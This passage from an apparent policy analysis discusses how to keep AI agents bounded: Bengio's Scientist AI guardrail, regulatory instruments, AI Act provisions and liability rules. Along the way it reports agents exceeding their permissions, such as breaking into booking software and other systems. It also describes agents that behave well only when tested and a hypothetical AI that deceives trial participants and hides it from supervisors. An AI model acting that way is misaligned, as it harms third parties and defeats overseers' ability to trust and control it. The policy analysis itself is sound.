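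It is doubtful whether this is still a non-agentic path, because the system that the guardrail checks is an agent with whatever goals its training produced, even though the guardrail itself has none. The combination is bounded AI, because the guardrail limits what the agent may do, but it is not a tool AI. Bengio and colleagues offer the guardrail as a precaution in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks, and say that more research is needed to know whether it would work against an agent that hides its goals. The prohibition that Bengio proposed with Cohen would still apply to the most capable long-term planners.

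Using Scientist AI as a cheap guardrail makes it easier to agree that every agent must have one. But it could make it harder to agree to forgo agents, because companies could cite the guardrail as a reason to keep building them.

Bengio has since moved further towards agents. He told Wiblin that his presentations had focused too much on the non-agentic predictor, and that the next step after the guardrail is an agent built on the same principles. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and choose an action based on those estimates.

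This resembles the loop that could turn Scientist AI into a dangerous agent, but with a safety goal and modified training. The plan therefore now depends on developers being able to build agents whose only goals are the ones people give them, rather than on customers doing without agents.

### What LawZero has proved

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, published its main theoretical result in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals.

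Training is partly random, so the same method could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a limit the designers have chosen. They group predictors by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem is

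P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common within a group, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the upper bound would be 1, which offers no reassurance.

The proof is short if one accepts that *C* has a limit, but showing that both numbers are small is harder. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

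That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one blind spot produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%.

For *C*, they argue that training does not directly push towards dangerous predictors, because it never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They call this property consequence invariance. A weather model trained this way would learn to forecast rain but would get no reward for causing it. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that training does reward.

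Nobody can yet calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of the predictor. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the safety estimate could miss a hazard that is absent from the data. Approving each answer separately is not enough, because small risks can add up. If every answer raised the odds of harm by 1% and the increases compounded, 500 answers would raise them about 145-fold.

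LawZero announced Bengio and colleagues' paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claiming that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true, safety could still cost money. The paper's argument for accuracy assumes enough data and computing power, but a customer wants to know how accurate the system will be for a given price. The theorem does not include training costs or lost sales.

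Some features of the design could make it more expensive. The full safety argument does not apply if LawZero starts from an existing language model. LawZero also has to convert its training material into statements labelled as facts or as things people said, and the paper sets requirements for this step but gives no finished method. Averaging over several explanations before answering uses more computing power. The design also rules out rewarding the predictor for results in the world, which is one of the main ways developers train agents. Experiments are needed to measure how much this reduces performance.

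### Lateness, cost and conversion into an agent

Critics doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time to matter. LawZero's answer is to work on a guardrail, which can be made quickly by adapting an existing model, and in parallel on a full Scientist AI trained from scratch, which will take longer. That way, it always has something to offer.

LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which gives faster results but loses the mathematical guarantees. Bengio told Wiblin that the project needs more engineers and computing power over the next year or two to speed up the work.

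When Wiblin pressed Bengio on whether the research would come too late, Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make it more likely to finish in time. Bengio also asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. If companies agreed, that could slow frontier AI development and give LawZero longer to catch up.

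Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more than current models, because it can use the same kinds of neural network and much of the same data. He says it might also be more capable, because he expects a system that learns causes to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin objected that companies would already be investing heavily if this were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the leading companies are too busy competing to spare people for a different approach. He thought it plausible that a company falling behind would be more willing to take the risk.

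His explanation is credible, but it would fit a bad idea as well as a good one that had been neglected. The comparisons between small models should provide better evidence. If an ordinary model scores 80% on a test and a Scientist AI of the same size scores 78%, LawZero will have a first measurement of how much performance the design loses, though the gap could widen or close in larger models.

Even if the two designs cost the same to train, LawZero would struggle to pay for a frontier-scale model because it has far less money than the companies it wants to match. It had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but such a model would cost billions. A guardrail that must be as capable as the best agents would also need a model of similar quality. Several companies could share one guardrail, but LawZero would have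 to persuade them to pay for it or find another funder.

Some critics object that a system that only predicts will lose to one that acts. Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that separate software could search databases or run code for the predictor, under rules that people can inspect. They leave the design of a full agent to later work. In the interview, Bengio said the same mathematics could be extended to agents, but the July theorem doesn't do this.

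Other critics worry that someone will convert a safe predictor into an unsafe agent. Bengio accepts that a person could remove the guardrail, or even tell the system to fend for itself. He now believes people are more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of it by accident, partly because he thinks he has found a technical way to prevent such accidents.

### What the argument assumes

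Bengio expects the design to need outside enforcement. The 2025 paper calls for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties as well as technical safeguards, and he has separately proposed compulsory insurance for developers. In the interview, he described a coalition, initially of democracies, whose members would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate other countries.

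Sharing could help with enforcement. If a country that broke the agreement lost its share, the share would work like the reward for compliance in the condition *G* < *pS* + *B*. But members would still need to detect violations, and Bengio says countries that distrust one another need better verification methods.

He assumes that Scientist AI will perform only slightly worse than its rivals, and possibly better. If it outperformed them, companies would adopt it without an agreement, and governments would mainly need to stop people from misusing it or removing its safeguards. If it performed somewhat worse, the agreement would have to give companies enough reason to use it anyway. He does not say how large a performance penalty the coalition could tolerate.

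The agreement has no end date. Research with Scientist AI might eventually show how to build a safe superintelligent agent, and the 2025 paper suggests people may need one to defend themselves against a rogue system. Countries could then relax the limits on agents that met the new safety standard, but they would still need rules against unguarded agents for as long as anyone could build one.

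## Design mandates and performance standards

A government that wants to keep AI agents within limits can tell developers how to build an agent, set the results an agent must achieve, or require developers to plan for the risks and record what they do.

A design mandate specifies how developers must build a system, while a performance standard sets a result and leaves the design to them. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a workshop summary, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) trace performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid but didn't specify how. A third type, the management-based rule, requires developers to plan for, document and audit their risks without fixing the design or the result.

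In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulations by the stage at which government intervenes. Management-based rules apply to a company's planning, design mandates to its actions, and performance standards to its output.

### Three rules for one purchasing agent

In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine and told it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. It did badly at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish, let someone have a PlayStation 5 for nothing and ended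 up more than $1,000 in the red.

Suppose a government wants to stop a similar agent, which buys supplies for companies, from spending money its customers haven't authorised. It could write any of these rules:

- **Design mandate:** The agent may not place an order above $500, or any order with a new supplier, until a named employee approves it. A separate program that the agent cannot alter must hold the payment credentials.
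- **Performance standard:** Customers must have authorised all but one in 10,000 of the agent's orders.
- **Management-based rule:** The developer must identify how the agent could spend money without authority, choose controls, monitor them, keep records and have an independent auditor check them every year.

Under the design mandate, the developer builds the approval step. An inspector tries to place a $600 order without approval, then a $10 order with a new supplier, and checks who can change the program that holds the credentials. The inspection might take an afternoon, and the inspector doesn't need to know how the model works. But it shows only that the step exists. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through 40% of the unwanted ones.

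Under the performance standard, the developer can use human approval, a guardrail, a better model or anything else that works, but the inspector has to measure the agent's error rate. To be 95% confident that the agent meets the standard of fewer than one error in 10,000 orders, the inspector needs to see about 30,000 orders without an error. If the true error rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in that many orders would be (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

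A customer that places 200 orders a day would take 150 working days to produce 30,000 orders. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would have that many within a day, but someone would still have to check whether the customer had authorised each one. At two minutes an order, checking would take 1,000 hours. If the developer then replaces the model, the old results may no longer apply.

The management-based rule could follow the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule for meat and poultry processors. Coglianese and Lazer describe how a processor draws a flow chart of its production, identifies the hazards at each stage and marks the "critical control points" where it can reduce them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it and plans what to do if a measurement exceeds it.

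For the purchasing agent, one control point might be a change to a supplier's bank details. The developer could require a phone call to the supplier before any payment to an account less than 30 days old. An inspector would read the plan, compare it with the records and take samples. Meat processors don't need advance approval for their plans, but inspectors can later find a plan inadequate or penalise a company for shipping contaminated food. An inspector of purchasing agents would similarly have to know enough to notice a hazard the developer left out.

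### Cost, innovation, evasion and ageing

If a fifth of a customer's 50,000 orders a year need approval, and each approval takes two minutes, the design mandate requires about 333 hours of work a year from that customer, or 333,000 hours across 1,000 customers. Under a performance standard, checking 30,000 orders for each of four new models a year would take 4,000 hours at the same rate. A performance standard can therefore require far less time when one test serves many customers, although the developer would also have to pay for any safeguards it used to pass the test.

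Small companies don't always benefit from the freedom to choose how to meet a performance standard. Some workshop participants pointed out that finding a method costs money, and that some companies would rather be told what to do. Planning also costs money, but Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan may lead them to savings they hadn't thought worth looking for.

A design mandate gives companies little reason to look for a better safeguard. If the mandate requires a clerk to check an AI agent's work, a vendor that invents a check twice as reliable can't sell it as a replacement for the clerk. This rigidity is partly the purpose for anyone who wants to sustain bounded AI, because no rival can gain by removing the person. Under a performance standard, a vendor can drop the clerk as soon as its agent passes the test without one. Such a standard protects bounded designs only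 where unrestricted agents fail the test or cost more to get through it.

Companies can evade all three rules. An agent could split a $900 order into two orders of $450, or a vendor could make approval automatic after ten minutes. The government can prohibit both tricks, but each prohibition makes the rule longer. Under a performance standard, a developer could tune its agent to the test or count doubtful orders as authorised. A company under a management-based rule could write an excellent plan and ignore it. Under the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act, companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must plan to use less, but they need not carry out their plans, which stay confidential.

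Design mandates can become outdated as the technology changes. If suppliers start selling subscriptions instead of single deliveries, a $40 monthly contract could fall under the $500 limit while committing the customer to far more in total. A performance standard of "one unauthorised order in 10,000" would stay relevant for longer, but the test used to check it might not, since the vending agent's results in one office did not reliably predict its results in another.

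Management-based rules can keep up with changing technology if companies revise their plans. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such disasters. Under a rule adopted in 1992, companies handling dangerous chemicals must certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. An AI developer on that schedule might replace its model several times between audits.

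### A test to trust or a definition that lasts

The choice between a design mandate and a performance standard depends mainly on whether the regulator has a trustworthy test or a definition that will still apply after products are redesigned. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, performance standards are suitable when the government can measure results cheaply, and design mandates when companies in an industry work in similar ways and technology changes slowly. When neither condition holds, management-based rules have the best theoretical case.

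Regulators can measure the purchasing agent's everyday mistakes, but not the chance that a powerful agent will escape human control. Participants in the workshop said that performance standards are harder to apply to rare catastrophes, because regulators have to predict performance rather than observe it. Predictions leave out some of the ways a disaster could happen and rely on assumptions, such as how people will react to a fire alarm. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its own data in a way that makes its plans look safe. Cohen and colleagues add that a capable AI agent may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

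A design mandate avoids the need to predict how safe a design will be, but it may only hide the uncertainty. Several participants called prescriptive rules a possible "fig leaf", because the amount of safety the required design provides may be unknown. For example, a rule that a person must approve every order looks equally strict whether that person stops 60% of bad orders or 6%.

AI models also change too quickly for most rules about their internal design to stay useful. A ban on one training method could become irrelevant within a year if developers got the same behaviour from another. But the systems around a model, such as bank accounts, email servers and user permissions, change much more slowly and are similar across companies. A design mandate on what an agent can access is therefore more likely to last than one on how its model works.

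### The case for design mandates

According to Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, regulators might prefer design standards when the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. Keeping payment credentials in a program separate from the AI agent is an old and well-understood precaution. An inspector can check it before the agent spends anything, whereas data on unauthorised orders arrives only after customers have lost money.

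A design mandate is the only one of the three instruments that can directly require bounded AI. A performance standard may make an approval step worthwhile, and a management-based rule may lead a developer to consider one, but both leave the decision to the developer.

An equivalency clause could reduce the cost by letting a company use another design if it demonstrates comparable performance. On the raw averages in Yan's experiment, a company whose staff reviewed only flagged actions would narrowly fail, because they would block 54% of unwanted actions rather than 60%. With a slightly better model, the company would pass and could ask people to approve far fewer orders. The clause would therefore gradually release companies from the bound as AI improved. That would be reasonable if the test were reliable, but a poor test would let companies abandon the bound without matching its performance.

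A government can also require a particular design and test how well it works. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires train cars that absorb some of the force of a crash, and sets how much they must absorb in crash tests. A similar rule for AI purchasing agents could require human approval of orders, and require reviewers to catch a minimum share of fake bad orders sent to them, which would expose reviewers who approve everything without reading it.

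### Guaranteed safe AI

A performance standard would be much more attractive if developers could replace the test with a proof. David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Bengio, proposed a way to do this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a mathematical world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a mathematical safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

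The specification for the purchasing agent could be that it sends money only to accounts a person has approved and keeps total spending within the budget. The world model would need to include the list of approved accounts, the budget and the payment program. The regulator would set the specification. An inspector would check the proof rather than 30,000 orders, so the agent would have no test to recognise and cheat on.

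The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of an unauthorised payment is at most one in a million per order. With 50,000 orders a year, the chance of at least one such payment in a year is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. A regulator could set the maximum acceptable probability in advance, as it might for a dam failure.

However, the proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. An order for live fish, within budget and from an approved supplier, would satisfy this specification. Someone would have to express mathematically what an office wants in order to rule it out. A proof that the agent will never help a fraudster would require a world model that predicts how fraudsters and employees behave. The workshop's objections to predicting rare events would also apply here, although outsiders could at least see and challenge the assumptions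 in a published model.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. Proofs of this kind were still limited to quite short programs when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. LawZero's theorem of July 2026 depends on two numbers that nobody can yet calculate, and it concerns the outcome of training rather than whether a particular agent's actions will be safe in a modelled world.

A standard that required proof could still help bounded designs. It is easier to describe everything an agent might do if it has five permitted actions and a list of approved suppliers than if it has full internet access. Developers would have a commercial reason to limit their agents, because the limits would make the proof cheaper. If regulators applied the standard to general agents today, it would amount to a ban, as Aguirre accepts for his tier 3.

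### The case for management-based rules

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and recommend management-based rules. They compare these rules to a leash, which gives a dog some freedom but protects people only if someone holds the handle. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' press release about the article, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they find AI too varied for prescriptive rules to work as well.

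The main advantage is that developers know more than regulators about their own systems. They can identify hazards that legislators have never heard of, and change their controls without waiting for a new law. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

For agents, however, perhaps no single company knows enough to write a good plan. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. A developer might know that its model tends to give in to persistent requests. The vendor that turns the model into a purchasing agent knows which accounts it can use, and the customer knows that its warehouse staff write orders in shorthand. Some risks appear only when these things combine. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with the regulated company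 that uses the agent, but also give others duties according to their knowledge and control.

Motive is also a problem. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that companies probably won't carry out expensive plans unless regulators can make them take public goals seriously. A developer that sells autonomy is unlikely to conclude from its own risk analysis that it should sell less of it. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that management-based strategies can bring improvements, but that these are not large or reliable enough for such strategies to be society's main approach.

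The evidence for the other instruments is not much better. In 2003, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation and found none, so the conditions they and Lazer describe come largely from theory, case studies and regulators' experience.

### Starting with principles or with limits

Governments can change instruments as they learn. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and co-authors recommend that governments begin with broad principles for the most advanced AI, closely supervise how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. Specific rules are easier and less expensive to enforce than principles, but they go out of date more quickly and encourage superficial compliance. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper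 on AI regulation in the United Kingdom, also recommends this approach.

A regulator might start with the principle that an AI purchasing agent must not spend money without its customer's authority. After a year, incident reports might show that most losses involved new suppliers. The regulator could then require human approval for orders from new suppliers and leave the rest to developers. Waiting for this evidence would spare it from imposing a rule that didn't help, such as a $500 spending limit.

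Such a process requires regulators who are comfortable using their judgement. Some participants in the 2003 workshop thought that regulators accustomed to enforcing precise rules might need years, or a generation or more, to adjust to the discretion that loose standards give them. Others expected regulators with more professional training to adapt faster. Companies may also dislike not knowing what an inspector will accept.

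Supporters of bounded AI, including Cohen and colleagues and Osogami, often want strict limits first and more freedom later. Starting with principles instead makes sense for purchasing, because a customer can recover from a few bad orders while the regulator learns, but it would be much riskier for an agent whose first serious failure might be permanent.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

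This combines a design mandate with a loose performance standard. A stop control is a design feature that an inspector can test, but "effectively" describes a result without giving a way to measure it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and its reference to different levels of autonomy implies that some systems will have a great deal. It comes closest to a firm limit for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

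Article 14 would not apply to most purchasing agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Buying office supplies is not one of those areas. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

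Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A stop button is useful only if someone notices in time that the agent has gone wrong. An agent that places 200 orders a day can make 200 mistakes before a supervisor who checks the log each evening sees any of them. The Act's drafters also assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, but an agent can change its approach as it works.

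The Act places separate, mostly management-based duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers must identify and reduce those risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how.

### Dismissals in California and chatbots in New York

Two American states have passed narrower laws that come closer to design mandates. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect in July 2027. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A manager must provide separate evidence to support the system's decision and can't simply approve it.

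The requirement for evidence makes the rule easier to enforce than an ordinary approval step. An inspector can't tell from a click whether a manager thought about a case, but can check whether the file contains anything besides the system's output. The rule should also remain useful as technology changes, since it applies to the employer's decision rather than to a type of software. A manager could still ask a second AI system to find the supporting evidence, and an inspector would then have to decide whose evidence it was.

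The extra work is manageable because dismissals are uncommon. If a company disciplines or dismisses 50 people a year and a manager spends a day on each, that takes 50 working days. Spending ten minutes collecting evidence on each of 50,000 purchases would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four full-time jobs. A rule like SB 947 therefore suits serious decisions that companies make infrequently.

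Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on companion chatbots on 28 October 2026. According to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), it defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits them when a chatbot talks to someone under 18. These include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, using flattery, and encouraging secrecy. The state's attorney general can sue developers, and the penalties can include shutting down the chatbot.

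Although the law refers to features, an inspector would mostly have to judge what the chatbot says. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. An example from the 2003 workshop involves a similar choice. A rule about plants beside railway tracks can require that they not become a fire hazard, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. A ban on flattery is like the fire-hazard rule, because two inspectors could read the same conversation and disagree.

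California has chosen a management-based rule for the same problem. A law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks and undergo an independent audit. If regulators collect comparable data on complaints and harm in the two states, they will have a rare chance to compare the two types of rule, though the children, companies and enforcement will also differ.

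### Frontier laws that regulate planning

The state laws on the most powerful models are management-based too. *SB 53*, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to write a framework describing how they manage risks. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill did not prescribe particular standards for developers' plans. Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, SB 53 also requires companies to publish their plans and carry them out.

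SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). California's technology department must recommend updates to the law every year. But companies need to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Regulators could miss early signs of trouble, such as an agent that breaks out of a test without hurting anyone.

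New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's frontier law are similar. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a developer has broken its own plan, but if the plan lets an agent work unsupervised for a month, the developer can allow that and still comply.

None of these frontier laws requires bounded AI. SB 947 limits how employers may use AI, and New York's chatbot law limits what some systems may say to children. These are bounds of a kind, but neither law limits how autonomous a purchasing or research agent may be.

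### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may go further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut down their models. After AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, he asked state agencies to reconsider some of the same measures. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November.

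The report described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* recommends that the state, rather than companies, set minimum standards for AI developers. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and keep assessing models during training, development and use. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which combines a design mandate with a test. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and a court would review the order afterwards.

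An agent can be fully autonomous until someone stops it, so a shutdown power doesn't make its design bounded. The recommendation closest to a bound is a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes this as when an AI model can design its successor without human input. If a law used that definition, a laboratory might avoid the cap by having one employee approve the final design.

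CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the proposal more broadly, as letting the government limit the use of AI to design AI. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Regulators could track that figure, although a laboratory whose models became more efficient could automate more of its research without using more computing power. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them into law.

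### Matching the rule to the bound

The best instrument depends on what the government wants to limit.

| What the rule limits | Most suitable instrument | What regulators must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts, payments and tools an agent can use | Design mandate | Test permissions and close loopholes |
| AI's role in rare, serious decisions about people | Design mandate requiring a person's own evidence | Tell from a file whether the person did the work |
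| Common errors, such as unauthorised small orders | Performance standard | Sample real use and agree on what counts as an error |
| How far ahead an agent may plan | Management-based rule, or a ban if one failure could be catastrophic | Find out how companies train agents and spot gaps in their plans |
| The use of AI to build AI | Management-based rule, with a cap once there is a reliable measure | Understand research at the laboratories |

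Design mandates require most of the skill at the beginning, when someone has to choose a good design and define it well. After that, inspectors with ordinary training in computer security could do much of the work. A performance standard requires statisticians and, if developers offer proofs, people who can judge a world model. Under management-based rules, companies write the plans, but inspectors have to know almost as much as the developers to recognise a bad one.

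California's proposal would get that knowledge from licensed verifiers. This could be faster than training state inspectors, but verifiers may depend on the companies they check. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. The report suggests that the state could revoke the licences of verifiers who lack independence and consider choosing which verifier checks each company.

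A regulator with few experts could probably enforce an approval rule for purchasing agents. It would have much more trouble judging a laboratory's plan for supervising AI research, where the advantage of an unrestricted design can grow with every new model.

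## Liability and compulsory insurance

Under liability law, a developer can choose any design without getting approval in advance, but it must pay for the harm its AI system causes.

Liability favours bounded AI if more autonomous systems do more harm. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an AI agent asked to get someone in Australia into a full exercise class allegedly broke into the reservation software and removed another customer. Suppose one vendor's booking agent does $5 million of damage to other people in an average year. A rival's agent has to ask a person before doing anything unusual, which costs the rival $3 million a year but cuts the damage to $1 million. The autonomous agent is $3 million a year cheaper to run if neither vendor pays for damage, but the bounded agent is $1 million cheaper if both pay for all of it.

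In general, the bounded design becomes cheaper overall when its performance penalty is smaller than the damages it saves. Nobody has to decide when to lift the limit, because the autonomous agent would again be cheaper if the first vendor reduced that agent's damage to less than $4 million a year.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this with a road accident case, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, by asking whether a developer ran the standard tests rather than whether it should have released such a system at all. A developer could then avoid liability by following common practice, however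 autonomous its agent was.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants them to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. Lawmakers set a precedent when they imposed strict liability on early aviation, as the law professor Bryan Choi points out in DT Next's *Product liability*.

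Critics worry that strict liability would hold back useful technology. Weil replies that it discourages a product only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. But this reply assumes that the developer collects most of the benefits. If a medical research agent is worth $10 billion to patients, earns its maker $1 billion and causes $2 billion of harm on average, the maker would drop a product that society would want to keep. Weil would rather subsidise such work directly than let developers leave the risks to other people.

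### Safe harbours for tools

Aguirre would reserve strict liability for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. This liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company that had built or hosted the system, and the companies would have to divide the cost. Aguirre expects ordinary lawsuits to take years and cost large companies too little to matter. He would therefore make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He would also let judges order a developer to stop.

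Developers of other systems could claim a "safe harbour", which would return them to ordinary fault-based liability. A system would qualify if it was weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe. For a small system, the developer would only have to give credible figures for its computation. For the other four kinds, an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve a safety case.

The safe harbour adds to the advantage of a bounded design. If a passive system does a fifth as much harm as an unrestricted agent, and courts find its developer careless in a fifth of those cases, the developer pays 4% as much in damages as the agent's developer. However, people harmed by a passive system whose developer was careful receive no compensation.

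Qualifying as passive may be hard. Aguirre requires that a system have very little ability to act "even under modest modification", and a short program can turn many chatbots into agents. Scientist AI might fail to qualify for the same reason.

Aguirre regards liability as a quick first step, because developers are already liable for damage and legislators could clarify the rules before anyone writes detailed standards. He concedes that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and wants regulation to do that instead.

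### A loss too large for the company to pay

Suppose an unrestricted agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. But if the developer can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is $200 million. The other $800 million falls on victims or taxpayers.

Bengio proposes compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. In a post about a Financial Times article on his proposal, he wrote that liability insurance could be an excellent market-based incentive for safety (Bengio, 2025). He told a conference in Montreal that regulators lack the expertise to police the most advanced models (*Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*, Hemmadi, 2025). He recommended that governments require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess their products.

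If the law required the developer to have $50 billion available for claims, from its own funds and insurance combined, its expected cost would rise to $500 million. The table shows whether that would make a bounded design worthwhile, assuming the design removes the risk completely.

| Available for claims | Expected annual cost | Penalty of $150 million | Penalty of $400 million | Penalty of $800 million |
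|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | Offset | Not offset | Not offset |
| $50 billion | $500 million | Offset | Offset | Not offset |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Offset | Offset | Offset |

A design that only halved the risk would offset half as much. None of these sums would offset the $4 billion a year that autonomy was worth to the company in the earlier example of compliance. Offsetting that much would require an annual risk above 4% if the full $100 billion were available, 8% if $50 billion were, and 20% if $20 billion were.

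Reddy explains that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear reactor operators to buy the maximum private insurance available. The Act also caps their liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, with strict but limited liability and mandatory insurance.

Weil opposes the cap. If liability stopped at $50 billion, a developer would have no financial reason to prevent a $50 billion loss from becoming a $100 billion one. He argues that a cap makes more sense for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of arbitrary capability.

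### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance can't cover every loss, and a court can't collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the legal system. Weil proposed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that courts charge for such risks earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

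The same method could close the gap in the $100 billion example. If there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, the company would have a 10% chance of a near miss each year. Punitive damages of $8 billion per near miss, which the company could afford, would add $800 million to its expected annual cost, bringing the total to the full $1 billion.

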